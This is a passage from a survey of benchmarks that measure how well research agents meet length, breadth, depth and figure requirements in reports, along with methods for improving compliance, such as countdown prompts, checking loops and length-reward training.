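Sharma and colleagues define breadth, like depth, as a property of the request. A request has high breadth if answering it takes more than five sources or draws on clearly separate fields, such as science and economics. People wrote and weighted all 2,593 rubric items for the 101 requests. The heaviest items cover what an adequate answer needs, and the lighter ones cover welcome extras. Every agent averaged below 68%, mainly because the agents missed implicit context and reasoned poorly about what they had retrieved.

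Huang and colleagues give results for the most demanding requests, with no credit for partly met items. Gemini's research agent met 57% of the items on very broad requests and 60% on requests that needed long chains of reasoning. OpenAI's agent met 53% and 58%, and Perplexity's met 51% and 48%. These are products from 2025, and the figures don't show that either kind of request is generally harder.

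*DRACO* (2026) uses real requests from users of Perplexity's research agent and grades breadth and depth together as one dimension, alongside accuracy, presentation and citations. In June 2026, the leaderboard site Steel.dev listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4% on *DRACO*. We can learn little about either model by comparing that score with Claude Opus 5's 57% in *DRBench Pro*, because *DRACO* rewards several qualities of a report, while *DRBench Pro* counts only whether the report includes particular facts from a tree the agent never saw.

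### Depth as finished analysis

The rubrics in *RubricAtlas* come closer to the ordinary meaning of depth than a chain of linked facts does. They are based on 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, language models extracted the analytical questions that recur across reports on different companies. The models then broke each question into the results a good answer must deliver, and each result into yes-or-no checks.

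One question for oil and gas producers is which capabilities give the firm an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. A report gets part of the credit for naming a capability and supporting it with figures that a reader can check. It gets the rest for comparing the firm with named competitors on the same measures and stating what would preserve or erode the advantage, so a report full of accurate production figures can still score badly. A comparison with an industry average instead of named competitors gets no credit.

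Ten models wrote reports as research agents, and two judge models graded the reports. The first judge's average scores ranged from 49.4 for MiniMax-M3 to 59.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 on a 100-point scale. The second judge scored the reports eight points lower on average and ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

The rubrics separate questions that most expert reports of a given type address from rarer questions that only a minority address. The researchers kept the rarer questions for their analytical depth. All ten agents did worse on them, by 13 to 20 points under the first judge. The rarer questions also separated the agents more. Claude Opus 5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro both scored about 67 on the common questions, but 54 and 48 on the rarer ones.

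In the same data, a typical report by a human expert addressed only 54% of the questions recorded for its type. This figure can't be compared directly with the agents' scores, because addressing a question is easier than delivering every result it calls for. But it suggests that expecting any single report to score 100 is unrealistic.

These scores measure whether an analysis is present, not whether it is right. The two judges agreed well on the checks, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on flaws such as overstated causes or missing steps in an argument, with a median kappa of 0.16 across ten kinds of flaw. Judge models can tell fairly consistently whether a report compares a firm with its competitors, but they agree much less on whether the comparison is sound.

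### Is length mistaken for depth?

Longer reports tend to score higher in several of these tests. The higher scores may be deserved, because longer reports contain more of what the rubric requires, or the graders may be mistaking length for substance.

In the fixed workflow of *DRBench Pro*, the seven models' ranking by coverage almost exactly matches their ranking by average length, which ranges from 630 words for Gemma 4 31B to 2,302 for Qwen3.8 Max. Across all 16 agents, the rank correlation between length and coverage is weaker, at about 0.5. Length doesn't fully explain coverage even in the fixed workflow, since the same three models still had the highest coverage in the rerun with a 1,200-word target.

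Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models with and without the 3,000-word limit. The rank correlation between average length and score was 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it. Part of that fall occurred because the graders never saw the text past 3,000 words, so a model gained nothing by writing it. But the ranking of the models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions. If length had been the main reason for the high scores, the limit should have changed the ranking much more. It is more likely that many of the models with more to contribute also write more when there is no limit.

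Longer reports also scored higher in *RubricAtlas*, which tried to remove the effect of length in two ways, with conflicting results. When it compared 1,607 pairs of reports whose lengths were within 20% of each other, Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the longest reports and led overall, fell behind GLM-5.3 and Doubao. When it instead adjusted all the scores statistically for length, Claude stayed first under both judges. Some of Claude's lead may come from writing more, but it is unclear how much.

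An experiment gives better evidence than a correlation about whether length itself raises scores. The researchers made 30 finished reports 40% longer, either by adding text from an unrelated kind of research or by repeating paragraphs. If length itself explained the association under the first judge, scores should have risen by 3.1 points. They rose by between 0 and 1.1 points compared with regrading the original reports, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The experiment rules out a large reward for obvious padding, but with so few reports it can't rule out a gain of two or three points.

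They also deleted the passages that answered one question. The score for that question fell by about two thirds, from 0.64 to 0.21 under the first judge, while scores for questions that shared none of the deleted text hardly changed. The grades therefore reflect the content fairly closely.

Padding in real reports is usually less crude. Models restate points, add general background or explain what the reader already knows, all of which stays on topic. The researchers say they did not test this kind of padding. Their results also apply to a judge that works through narrow yes-or-no checks, but a judge that scores reports by degrees on its own criteria, as in *DeepResearch Bench*, may be more likely to reward padding.

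### Whether asking for depth makes a difference

None of the studies described here varies only the depth that the client asks for. Sharma and colleagues vary how much reasoning a question needs, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues vary the length limit and the reasoning effort. Huang and colleagues send each agent one version of each request, so their results show how deep the reports are but not whether an agent would write a deeper report if the client asked for one.

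Researchers could test this directly by giving the same agent the same topic, sources and word limit, and changing only one sentence of the request. One version would ask for an overview of all the main directions, and another for a deep account of the few that matter most. They would have to run each version several times, because reports also differ from run to run. If the agent followed the instruction, the deep accounts should score higher on depth and lower on breadth than the overviews, as in the two reports on Lew Grade.

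Without the fixed word limit, the result would be hard to interpret, because an agent told to "go into depth" could write twice as much about everything, which would probably raise both scores. A stricter test would ask for depth on one topic, such as how Grade financed his films, and check whether the extra detail appears there or is spread across the whole report.

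## How well do multimodal agents meet such requirements?

Expert reports often draw on images as well as text. An insurance assessor works from photographs, a historian from scanned letters, and a market analyst from charts whose underlying numbers may not be available. Models that take in both are called vision-language models, and tasks or agents that involve both are called multimodal.

Images make a request harder to meet because the agent has more to read and has to interpret any charts. To find a company's 2023 sales in a bar chart, the agent has to pick out the right bar, match its colour to the legend and judge its height against the axis. If the report must contain figures, the agent can also leave one out, print a caption without its figure, draw a pie chart when the client wanted a line chart, or draw the right kind of chart from invented numbers.

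### Reading the sources

*AnalystBench* (Pham, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets language models 20 report-writing tasks based on real professional reports. The source documents contain both text and images and run to millions of tokens, more than many models can take in at once. A checklist validated by experts scores each report. GPT-5.1, the best model, scored above 90% on executive summaries but only 25% to 40% on tasks that required combining material from across a large collection. The military briefs in *MA-Bench* similarly did better on facts stated in a single document than on facts that required combining several documents.

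GPT-5.1 did much better as a coding agent, which can write and run programs, than when it wrote the report directly. Its checklist score rose by 20 percentage points and its visual coverage score by 37. A likely reason is that a coding agent can open files one at a time and draw charts with a program. DeepSeek-R1, an older open model, lost 3 points with the same change, so the tools help only a model that can use them well. Expert reviewers found that the reports stuck to their sources and separated fact from interpretation, but often fell short in clarity, numerical precision and usefulness for making decisions.

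*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checks more directly whether a model has understood the images it was given. Each of its 140 tasks includes images, such as screenshots, charts or diagrams. A judge model marks the report out of 10 against a written account of what the images show, and fails it if the mark is below 6. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on this check, each scoring 46.4 out of 100. This is probably the percentage of tasks passed, since 65 of 140 is 46.4%. Gemini's research agent had the highest overall score of the 25 systems, 49.4 against a median of 35.1, but scored only 35.7 on this check.

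The models often misread small details such as numerals, dates, labels and table cells. These errors can do more damage in a research agent than in a model that only answers questions about a picture. If the agent misreads a date at the start, it may search for the wrong year and write a well-organised, well-cited report on the wrong events. The report could still seem to cover every requested item.

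Every task in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* includes images, so it can be used to compare models that can see images with models that can't, but it can't show whether multimodal tasks are harder than text-only ones. Qwen3 VL, which can see images, scored 43.6 on the visual check, while its text-only relative scored 17.1. But Qwen3 VL did worse on citations, and its overall score was slightly lower (35.1 against 36.0). The two models also differ in other ways, so vision may not have caused the lower scores.

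### Delivering the figures

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether research agents deliver the figures a client requests. Its 100 tasks call for reports that combine text with charts and retrieved images, usually one to five per report. One sample task, on competition between online retailers, requests a bar chart of monthly users at Temu, Shein and Amazon and a diagram of how direct shipping from abroad works. Experts helped write and revise the tasks. Each task's checklist contains only what the request states, so a missed item means the agent did not follow an instruction.

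A judge model gives each item 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if the report partly meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Placeholders such as "Figure 1: [to be inserted]", diagrams made of typed characters and references to missing figures get no credit. In the table, "instruction alignment" is the average result, and a separate score measures whether charts agree with their cited sources. The researchers ran their own system, TVIR-Agent, with three different models.

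| System | Instruction alignment | Agreement of charts with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Genspark | 83.7 | 40.3 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 77.6 |
| Perplexity | 81.0 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Manus 1.6 | 74.1 | 56.0 |
| TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 | 72.0 | 77.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60.7 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.3 | no figures |

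The median score for instruction alignment is 76.7. Because partly met items earn half marks, a system with that score could have fully met anywhere from 53% of the items, if it partly met all the others, to 77%, if it missed all the others. For Genspark, the range is 67% to 84%.

Gemini's research agent scored 58.3 even though its reports contained no figures. Grok produced figures but scored only two points higher. A client therefore can't tell from a middling score, or even a fairly high one, whether a report includes figures.

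A high score for instruction alignment also doesn't mean that the charts are right. Ma and colleagues didn't trust current models to judge a long report and all its images together, so the judge reads a text version with captions in place of the figures. Before that, they blank out the links to broken or missing figures, and the judge looks at each figure separately and rewrites misleading captions. This should catch a missing chart or one on the wrong subject, but it could easily miss a bar of the wrong height.

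The score for agreement with sources covers some of that gap. Perplexity's research agent came third on instruction alignment but averaged only 8.4 on this score. A chart with a usable source gets at least 10, however badly it contradicts that source, so some of the agent's reports, probably most, must have had no chart or no usable source for one.

An agent can also plan figures and then fail to make them. TVIR-Agent starts with an outline that lists the charts for each section. With GLM-4.7, it planned an average of 8.7 charts per report but made only 3.3, apparently because it spent too many of its limited steps on searching. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made 95% of the charts it planned. A report that lacks some planned charts may still meet the client's request, because the agent planned more charts than most clients asked for. But the GLM version scored nine points lower than the Claude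 version on instruction alignment.

As the tasks became more complex, instruction alignment generally fell while scores for analytical depth and breadth tended to rise. The harder tasks have more questions as well as more figures, so the figures may not have caused the fall. Still, the results suggest that a report can gain depth and breadth while following instructions less closely.

The newer models that have replaced these systems still have the problem. *MM-ReportBench* (November 2026) tests more than 20 models on turning raw tables into reports with charts, and finds "critical weaknesses across the board".

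### Reports with about 19 stated requirements

In *Deep-Reporter*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 247 tasks from published reports on subjects such as finance, health and history. Each task has an outline. On average, the outlines have 5.6 sections with 3.4 required points per section, or about 19 points in all. The models receive these points before they write, so here too a model that misses a point has failed to follow an instruction. The models then search a fixed collection of web pages, documents and 95,000 images for material.

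The best of 19 set-ups scored 37.9 out of 100, the median was 18.4, and the simplest, which searched once and then wrote, scored about 5. Each report was scored against a reference that GPT-4.1 drafted and experts corrected. The score combines how well the report followed the outline, how well it used images and how coherent it was, so it isn't the percentage of the report's 19 requirements that were met. All the writing models were open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 families, which are well behind the best models of 2026.

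The separate scores for one model, Qwen3-32B, show that following an outline and using images are different skills. Ye and colleagues tested it before and after training on examples of the task. Its score for the required points hardly moved, from 38.9 to 39.7, but its score for the content of sections, which includes how well images fit the text, rose from 12.2 to 41.7. Before training, it cited only two images per report, and fewer than one in five were on the list of relevant images. The published reports behind the tasks had between nine and ten images on average. (The model never saw the images as it wrote, because the system gave it written descriptions of them.)

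### Text-only and multimodal tasks compared

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested ten research agents on 70 text-only tasks and 30 multimodal tasks with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets. A judge model scored their reports on qualities including coverage and instruction following. The company MiroMind created the benchmark, and its own MiroThinker agents came top.

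| Research agent | Change in length on multimodal tasks | Coverage: text-only | Coverage: multimodal | Instructions: text-only | Instructions: multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | −42% | 80.6 | 72.7 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | −47% | 79.2 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.6 |
| OpenAI | −28% | 78.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −34% | 77.4 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15% | 73.3 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 62.8 |
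| ChatGLM | −58% | 69.9 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 71.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −64% | 69.8 | 63.1 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Grok | −34% | 67.3 | 61.8 | 74.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | −63% | 64.0 | 46.8 | 69.9 | 52.9 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | −46% | 61.2 | 58.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 |

All ten agents wrote shorter reports on the multimodal tasks and scored lower on both measures. Images may not be the cause, because the two sets contain different tasks. Some of the multimodal tasks were designed to need only one round of searching and "a concise response", which would shorten the reports whatever was in the attachments. The judge also writes new criteria for every task, so a coverage score of 70 may not mean quite the same thing in both sets.

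The tasks also come from different sources. All 30 multimodal tasks are based on patterns in real users' requests, but half of the text-only tasks were generated automatically from current news, and most agents scored higher on those. On average, the ten agents' scores for report quality were 5.4 points lower on the multimodal tasks than on the text-only ones. Without the news-based tasks, the gap shrinks to 4.6 points, so some of it is due to the tasks' sources rather than to images, but most of it remains.

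The reports' shorter length doesn't explain their lower coverage well either. ChatGLM's reports were 58% shorter and lost 2.8 points of coverage, but OpenAI's were only 28% shorter and lost 7.6. On average, the share of factual claims that were correct fell by only about 0.2 points. So on these tasks, the agents' coverage and instruction-following declined more than their accuracy did, much as omissions outnumber errors in text-only reports.

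Overall scores, which also include accuracy and the research process, fell less consistently. *MiroEval* describes a drop of 3 to 10 points for most systems, but only five of the ten systems in its results lost 3 points or more, and Grok's score rose slightly. A better-controlled test would give agents the same request twice, once with the data in a chart and once with the same numbers in a typed table.

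### Requested lengths

The comparison of report lengths in *MiroEval* includes no requested length, so the shorter reports broke no length instruction. It also gives no unit, so only the proportions between the lengths are meaningful. The main scores in *TVIR* and *Deep-Reporter* don't include length deviation, so they can't show whether a multimodal agent would keep to 1,000 words.

In *LIFEBENCH*, which tested only text, most models controlled length less well when their input was long. A single image can take up thousands of tokens, so a request with a dozen charts might have the same effect as one with many pages of text, although images could affect length control differently.

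Figures also make it less clear what counts towards the limit. An ordinary word counter can't read the labels and notes inside a chart saved as an image, so an agent could meet a word limit by moving text into its figures. Under a page limit, the same chart might use up half a page of the allowance. A client who wants both figures and a firm limit should say whether captions, tables and the text inside charts count.

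## What makes agents comply better?

Models lose track of how much they have written, so most remedies for length help them keep count. The model can write numbers into the text, a separate program can do the counting, or training can make the model better at judging length. Breadth and depth can't be counted in the same way, and the remedies that improve them mostly make the agent do more work.

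### Settings and prompts

The easiest control to apply is a cap on output tokens, which developers commonly offer to people who build on their models. A cap guarantees a maximum length, but the model usually writes without taking it into account, so a text that reaches the cap stops there, often in mid-sentence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a "verbosity" setting with low, medium and high levels. This setting can make answers shorter in general, but it can't specify a length such as 1,000 words.

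A prompt can do more. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, told models to write a numbered marker before every word, counting down from the requested length. A six-word sentence would look like this:

`<6>Sales <5>fell <4>sharply <3>in <2>early <1>spring. <0>`

A program then removes the markers. The model doesn't have to keep count, because it only reads the last number and writes the next one down. Spacing the markers further apart would require some silent counting, which models do badly even over short distances. When asked how many words were in a ten-word sentence, eleven models answered correctly less than 20% of the time on average.

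Xie and Lee asked for passages of specific lengths, from 1 to 1,000 words, first with a plain instruction and then with the countdown. The table gives the share of passages with exactly the requested number of words.

| Model | Plain instruction | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |
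| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6% | 38.9% |

These are large gains, but some of the remaining failures are worse than before. o4-mini's average miss grew from 4% of the target to 48%, because it sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers. On the exact targets of *LIFEBENCH*, all seven models hit the length more often with the countdown, but three of them missed by more on average. GPT-4.1's Length Score improved from 63 to 86.

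The countdown can also make the writing worse. On 175 general questions with a set answer length, it raised the share of GPT-4.1's answers at the exact length from 9.7% to 74.9%, but a judge model's rating of the answers fell from 4.8 to 4.1 out of 10. (Compliance is above 95% in the paper's abstract but 74.9% in its results table.) When Xie and Lee had the model write a free draft before the countdown version in the same response, the rating rose to 5.3 and 66.9% of answers were the exact length.

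The countdown can also more than triple the number of output tokens. If each marker takes three tokens, a 1,000-word text needs about 3,000 tokens for markers on top of roughly 1,300 for the words. A free draft adds another 1,300. A program must remove the markers before anyone can comfortably read the text, and a client with such a program could use it to count the words of an ordinary draft instead. The countdown therefore makes most sense when the count must be exact and there is time for only one response.

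A lighter option is to prompt the model to plan the text and count words as it writes. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) tested this on seven models and found that five followed length instructions more closely, with the average gap between requested and actual length shrinking by up to 37.6%.

### Checking length with a program

A program can also count the words in a finished draft, send the model the error and ask for a revision. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The system answers patients' questions from hospital notes in at most 75 words and cites the sentences it relies on. A program checks each answer's length, citations and format. If an answer fails, the program sends it back to the model with a message naming the specific error.

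| Attempts so far | Compliant, development set | Compliant, test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Final | 100% | 100% |

Each answer could be corrected up to five times, and the last few apparently needed all five corrections. On the test set, where the hospital notes were longer, 95% of the errors were in word count. This fits the finding that agents control length less well when the input is long.

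Going by the rates in the table, the loop took only about 1.9 attempts per test answer on average. Part of the problem was avoidable, because the prompt for draft answers set a target of 70 to 75 words, close enough to the limit that a miscount of a few words would break it. A target of 65 words would probably have made more answers comply on the first attempt, with some loss of content.

The loop fixed only what the program checked. On 20 development questions, the answers were about as long as those written by clinicians (73 words against 74) but harder to read, with a US school grade of 13.9 against 10.7 on a standard readability formula. Arvan and colleagues then tried three steps: write an answer without the limit, rewrite it in a clinician's style, and then enforce the limit. This lowered the grade to 12.5 but took 9.5 times as long.

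In the blog post *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, Arvan calls the first-pass rate of 64.3% "the real number", because the surrounding program is responsible for the rest. The first-pass rate is the right one for comparing models, but a client who receives only checked answers has more reason to care about the final rate, the delay, and whether the program checks everything that matters.

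Revising in a loop is also easier with a maximum than with an exact target, where a revision can overshoot in the other direction. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) gave models precise feedback on exact-length tasks and sorted the revision sequences that still ended in failure, 4,622 from models run locally and 650 from models reached through their developers' services. The counts show that a model can be told exactly how far off it is and still not fix the text, but they aren't failure rates.

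A program can also report the count while the model is writing. Xiao and colleagues did this at the ends of sentences, then trained models on texts containing these counts so that the models learned to use the feedback. Counting takes almost no time, but a company that serves many users at once generates their texts in batches, and stopping to insert counts interrupts the batch.

### Checking breadth and depth

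The same loop can check breadth if the request lists its items. A judge model reads the draft, names the missing items and sends the draft back. But unlike a length check, the judge can make mistakes. If it overlooks a gap, the loop ends and the gap stays. If it raises a false alarm, the agent adds unnecessary text. A judge that wrongly marks just 5% of covered items as missing will send back nearly half of the reports that cover all twelve requested items. Each repair also adds words and can push the draft over the length limit, so the agent has to recheck both length and breadth after every change.

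When the request doesn't list its items, the agent has to decide what is missing. In the fixed workflow of *DRBench Pro*, the model checks for gaps and can then do an extra round of research. Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest coverage of the seven models, did so in 89% of cases, and Qwen3.8 Max, which had the highest, did so in 67%. Huang and colleagues found only a weak association between extra rounds and coverage. An extra round may still help, since a model with thinner notes has more gaps to fill, but it doesn't close them all.

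Depth is harder still because a loop needs a stopping point. A word limit provides one, but almost any report could go deeper. When a judge model's feedback calls for more depth, the agent usually adds text, and judge models often disagree about whether an argument has missing steps. The client can help by replacing "go into depth" with things a reader can check for, such as "for each cause, give the evidence and the strongest rival explanation". These checks cover only part of depth, and an agent could still pass them with a weak rival explanation.

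### Controlling the model's choice of tokens

Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can intervene earlier. Before each new token, the model gives every possible token a score, and a program can change those scores. He and colleagues used this to stop models from abandoning long texts. Their method, GLoBo, needs no training and follows a few rules:

- When a section reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then raises the score of the next section's title.
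- If no such break comes within a set margin (100 tokens, for example), the program raises the title's score anyway.
- Until the last section has begun, the program blocks the token that ends the text.
- It also blocks the polite closing phrases with which models tend to give up.

On the task that called for 100 sections and about 20,000 words, Qwen2.5-7B had averaged 445 words. With GLoBo it averaged 15,651, and its length varied by 14% between runs. The judge's quality rating stayed at 86.7%, and the writing was only about 11% slower. (The paper's headline figures, 148% more text and 69% less volatility, compare GLoBo with LongWriter-8B and not with the model it was built on.)

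This is strong evidence that a model that quits early is often able to continue. But the average was still 22% short of the target, and the task was to write a story. A report writer that can't stop may run out of facts before it has filled every section, and then have to repeat itself or invent something.

*Length Value Model* (2026) controls length less rigidly. It trains a separate model to estimate how much text is still to come, and uses the estimate to steer the writing model without retraining it.

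### Training for length

Training costs more at the start, but afterwards the model needs no markers or retries. In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If $L$ is the number of words written and $c$ the number requested, the reward is

$$R = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

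For a request of 1,000 words, a text of 800 or 1,200 words earns 0.8, and one of 2,000 words or more earns nothing.

The model writes four answers to each request, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. This can reward bad answers. If the four have 300, 350, 400 and 450 words, the last one looks good by comparison even though it is 55% too short. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second task that uses every answer, however bad its length. The model gets its own text back with the question of how many words it contains, and learns from the correct number. The training minimises

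$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{writing}} + \lambda_t \,\text{loss}_{\text{counting}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{0.01}{2}\left[1 + \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

where $t$ is the current training step and $T$ the total number of steps. The weight on counting starts at 0.01, falls to 0.005 halfway through and reaches zero at the end, so the model concentrates on counting early and on writing to length later.

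The table gives Length Scores on *LIFEBENCH* for the four models they trained, with targets below 4,000 words.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | Reward and counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

The reward produced about two thirds of the gain, and the counting task added the rest. Practice at counting alone hardly changed how well the models wrote to length. The falling weight also mattered, as Qwen2.5-7B scored only 73.4 when the weight stayed constant. Across three tests of length control, the full method gained about 21 points on average.

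It lowered scores on four tests of general ability by 1.45 points on average. The one large loss was Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 82.5 to 74.5 on school maths problems, while Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly overall. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much a leading model would gain or lose.

A simpler method, training on example answers of the right length, made all four models worse at *LIFEBENCH*. Rajendhran and colleagues had a similar failure when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on human-written stories. The model then wrote far too much, and its writing was much worse.

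POLARIS trains models to write stories using reinforcement learning, with a reward mainly for quality. A judge model scores each story, and the reward subtracts penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length. Each group of five attempts also includes a human-written story, which gives the model a better example to learn from than its own attempts. The training used 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Including the judge model's fees, it cost just under $500 per model.

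The model's stories went from 9% too long on average to 1% too short within the range of lengths it had trained on. At 8,000 to 12,000 words, they fell further short, from 88% of the requested length to 72%, but their quality rose from −12 to 44, on a scale where human stories scored 71. A client would surely prefer the shorter, better stories, but POLARIS mostly improves the quality of long stories and only partly corrects missed word counts. Rajendhran and colleagues also found that training often became unstable when the length penalty dominated, so teaching one model to meet both length and quality goals at once may be difficult.

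### Writing to a plan

An agent can write a long text as a series of short ones. It first makes an outline with a place for every requested item and a word allowance for each section. It then writes one section at a time while a program counts the words. If a 3,000-word report has twelve sections, each starts with an allowance of 250 words. If the first six sections use 1,700 words, 1,300 remain, and the program reduces the allowance for the other six to about 217 words each.

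This should help with both length and breadth, because models control length better in short texts than in long ones, and each item has a section that the program can check. Random errors also partly cancel. If each section independently runs 15% over or under its allowance, the whole report will typically be off by about 4%. If a model always writes 15% too much, the errors don't cancel, so the program has to adjust the later allowances.

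A model that writes each section separately may have to reread its sources every time, and the sections tend to repeat each other. Agents also don't always follow their outlines. One version of TVIR-Agent made fewer than half of the charts it had planned.

### Depth and breadth as settings

Some agents let the user set depth and breadth as numbers. Static-DRA, which Prateek (2025), in *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent*, describes, splits a topic into subtopics and then splits those again. The depth setting, $d$, fixes how many times it may split. The breadth setting, $b$, fixes how many subtopics the first split may produce, and each later split may produce two fewer. The largest number of subtopics it will research is therefore

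$$\prod_{i=0}^{d-1} \max(b - 2i,\, 1)$$

With a depth of 2 and a breadth of 5, the agent runs 5 × 3, or 15, web searches. For each search, it keeps up to five relevant results and writes a piece of the report. It then places the pieces in order under their headings, so nothing controls the total length.

With these settings and Gemini 2.5 Pro as its model, Static-DRA scored 34.7 on *DeepResearch Bench*, where 50 means as good as the reference report. Google's own research agent, also built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 49.7. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without Static-DRA's workflow, is the more telling comparison:

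| System | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-DRA | 35.1 | 30.5 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, earlier version | 31.8 | 24.6 | 40.2 |

Static-DRA's reports were broader and deeper but followed instructions slightly less well. One of Prateek's examples suggests how this can happen. The user asked about the investment philosophies of Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger. At the highest settings, the agent also planned research on George Soros, whom the user hadn't mentioned. Such settings control how much the agent researches, and more research can lead it away from the question.

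Prateek reports that higher settings gave higher scores, but the comparison covers three combinations of settings on this one topic. It is too small to show how much each setting contributes, or whether raising the depth setting makes reports deeper without also making them broader.

### More searching

The largest gain in coverage came from an agent that did far more work. Huang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 24 requests in both their own fixed workflow and Open Deep Research, a free research agent from the software company LangChain.

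| Average per report | Fixed workflow | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 45.4% | 57.1% |
| Breadth | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Depth | 46.5% | 63.3% |
| Searches | 10 | 134 |
| Calls to the model | 28 | 693 |
| Words | 1,437 | 7,130 |

The improvement brought a fairly light model within two points of Claude Opus 5, which scored 58.7% on the same requests. Most of the gain was in depth. It came with about 13 times as many searches and a report five times as long. The number of model calls rose even more, although the two set-ups count them differently and about 92% of the calls in Open Deep Research only summarised web pages.

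The comparison can't separate the causes of the difference, because Open Deep Research searched the live web while the fixed workflow searched a copy of Wikipedia, and Open Deep Research's longer reports had room for more facts. The extra length alone could explain a good part of the difference. In the fixed workflow, even the small cut needed to meet a 1,200-word target lowered the model's coverage by 5 points. Open Deep Research would have to cut its reports by 83% to meet the same target, and nobody has measured how much of its advantage would remain.

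## What do these failures mean for relying on agents in expert work?

Anyone can check a report's length in seconds, but an expert may need days to check its analysis. If agents that can't keep to a word limit also tended to produce poor analysis, clients could save a lot of time by rejecting them on length alone.

### From easy requirements to hard ones

In *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, Mo Arvan argues for this kind of inference in medicine, using the system that answers patients' questions in at most 75 words and often needed corrections to stay within that limit. Clinical work tolerates almost no errors, and a word limit is a simple requirement that the prompt states and a program can check. Arvan concludes that a system that can't meet it nearly every time hasn't earned trust on reading level, tone or clinical accuracy, which are harder to check.

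The corrected answers show that a model's writing can pass a check on length and still differ from an expert's. They matched clinicians' answers in number of words and sentences, but when Arvan's team compared 45 features of the language, eight still differed significantly. The model used longer words and denser, more noun-heavy prose, which the standard automatic scores for such answers did not detect.

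Arvan's claim about failed checks is harder to defend, because a word limit is easy to verify but not easy for a language model to meet. The model writes in tokens and keeps no exact count. An overrun should worry a client much less if the agent just counts badly than if it is careless with instructions in general, since that carelessness would affect the analysis too.

The errors in Arvan's own test point towards bad counting. Nearly all of them were in word count, so a model that kept exceeding 75 words rarely broke the rules on citations and format. (A program can verify that an answer cites its sources, but not that the sources support it.)

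### Overruns and scores in *MA-Bench*

The military briefs allow a broader test because twenty models had the same 3,000-word limit and were scored with the same expert rubrics. The table lists the overruns alongside the results from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, in order of score.

| Model | Score | Briefs over the limit | Required items met | Wrong moves per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.574 | 23 of 30 | 59% | 3.5 |
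| Grok 4.6 | 0.540 | 25 of 30 | 55% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 27 of 30 | 53% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.505 | 21 of 30 | 52% | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.485 | 0 of 50 | 49% | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.481 | 10 of 30 | 51% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.460 | 0 of 30 | 47% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.452 | 17 of 30 | 47% | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.434 | 29 of 30 | 44% | 3.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.430 | 23 of 30 | 45% | 3.9 |
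| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.428 | 39 of 50 | 46% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.410 | 0 of 30 | 44% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.393 | 0 of 30 | 41% | 4.3 |
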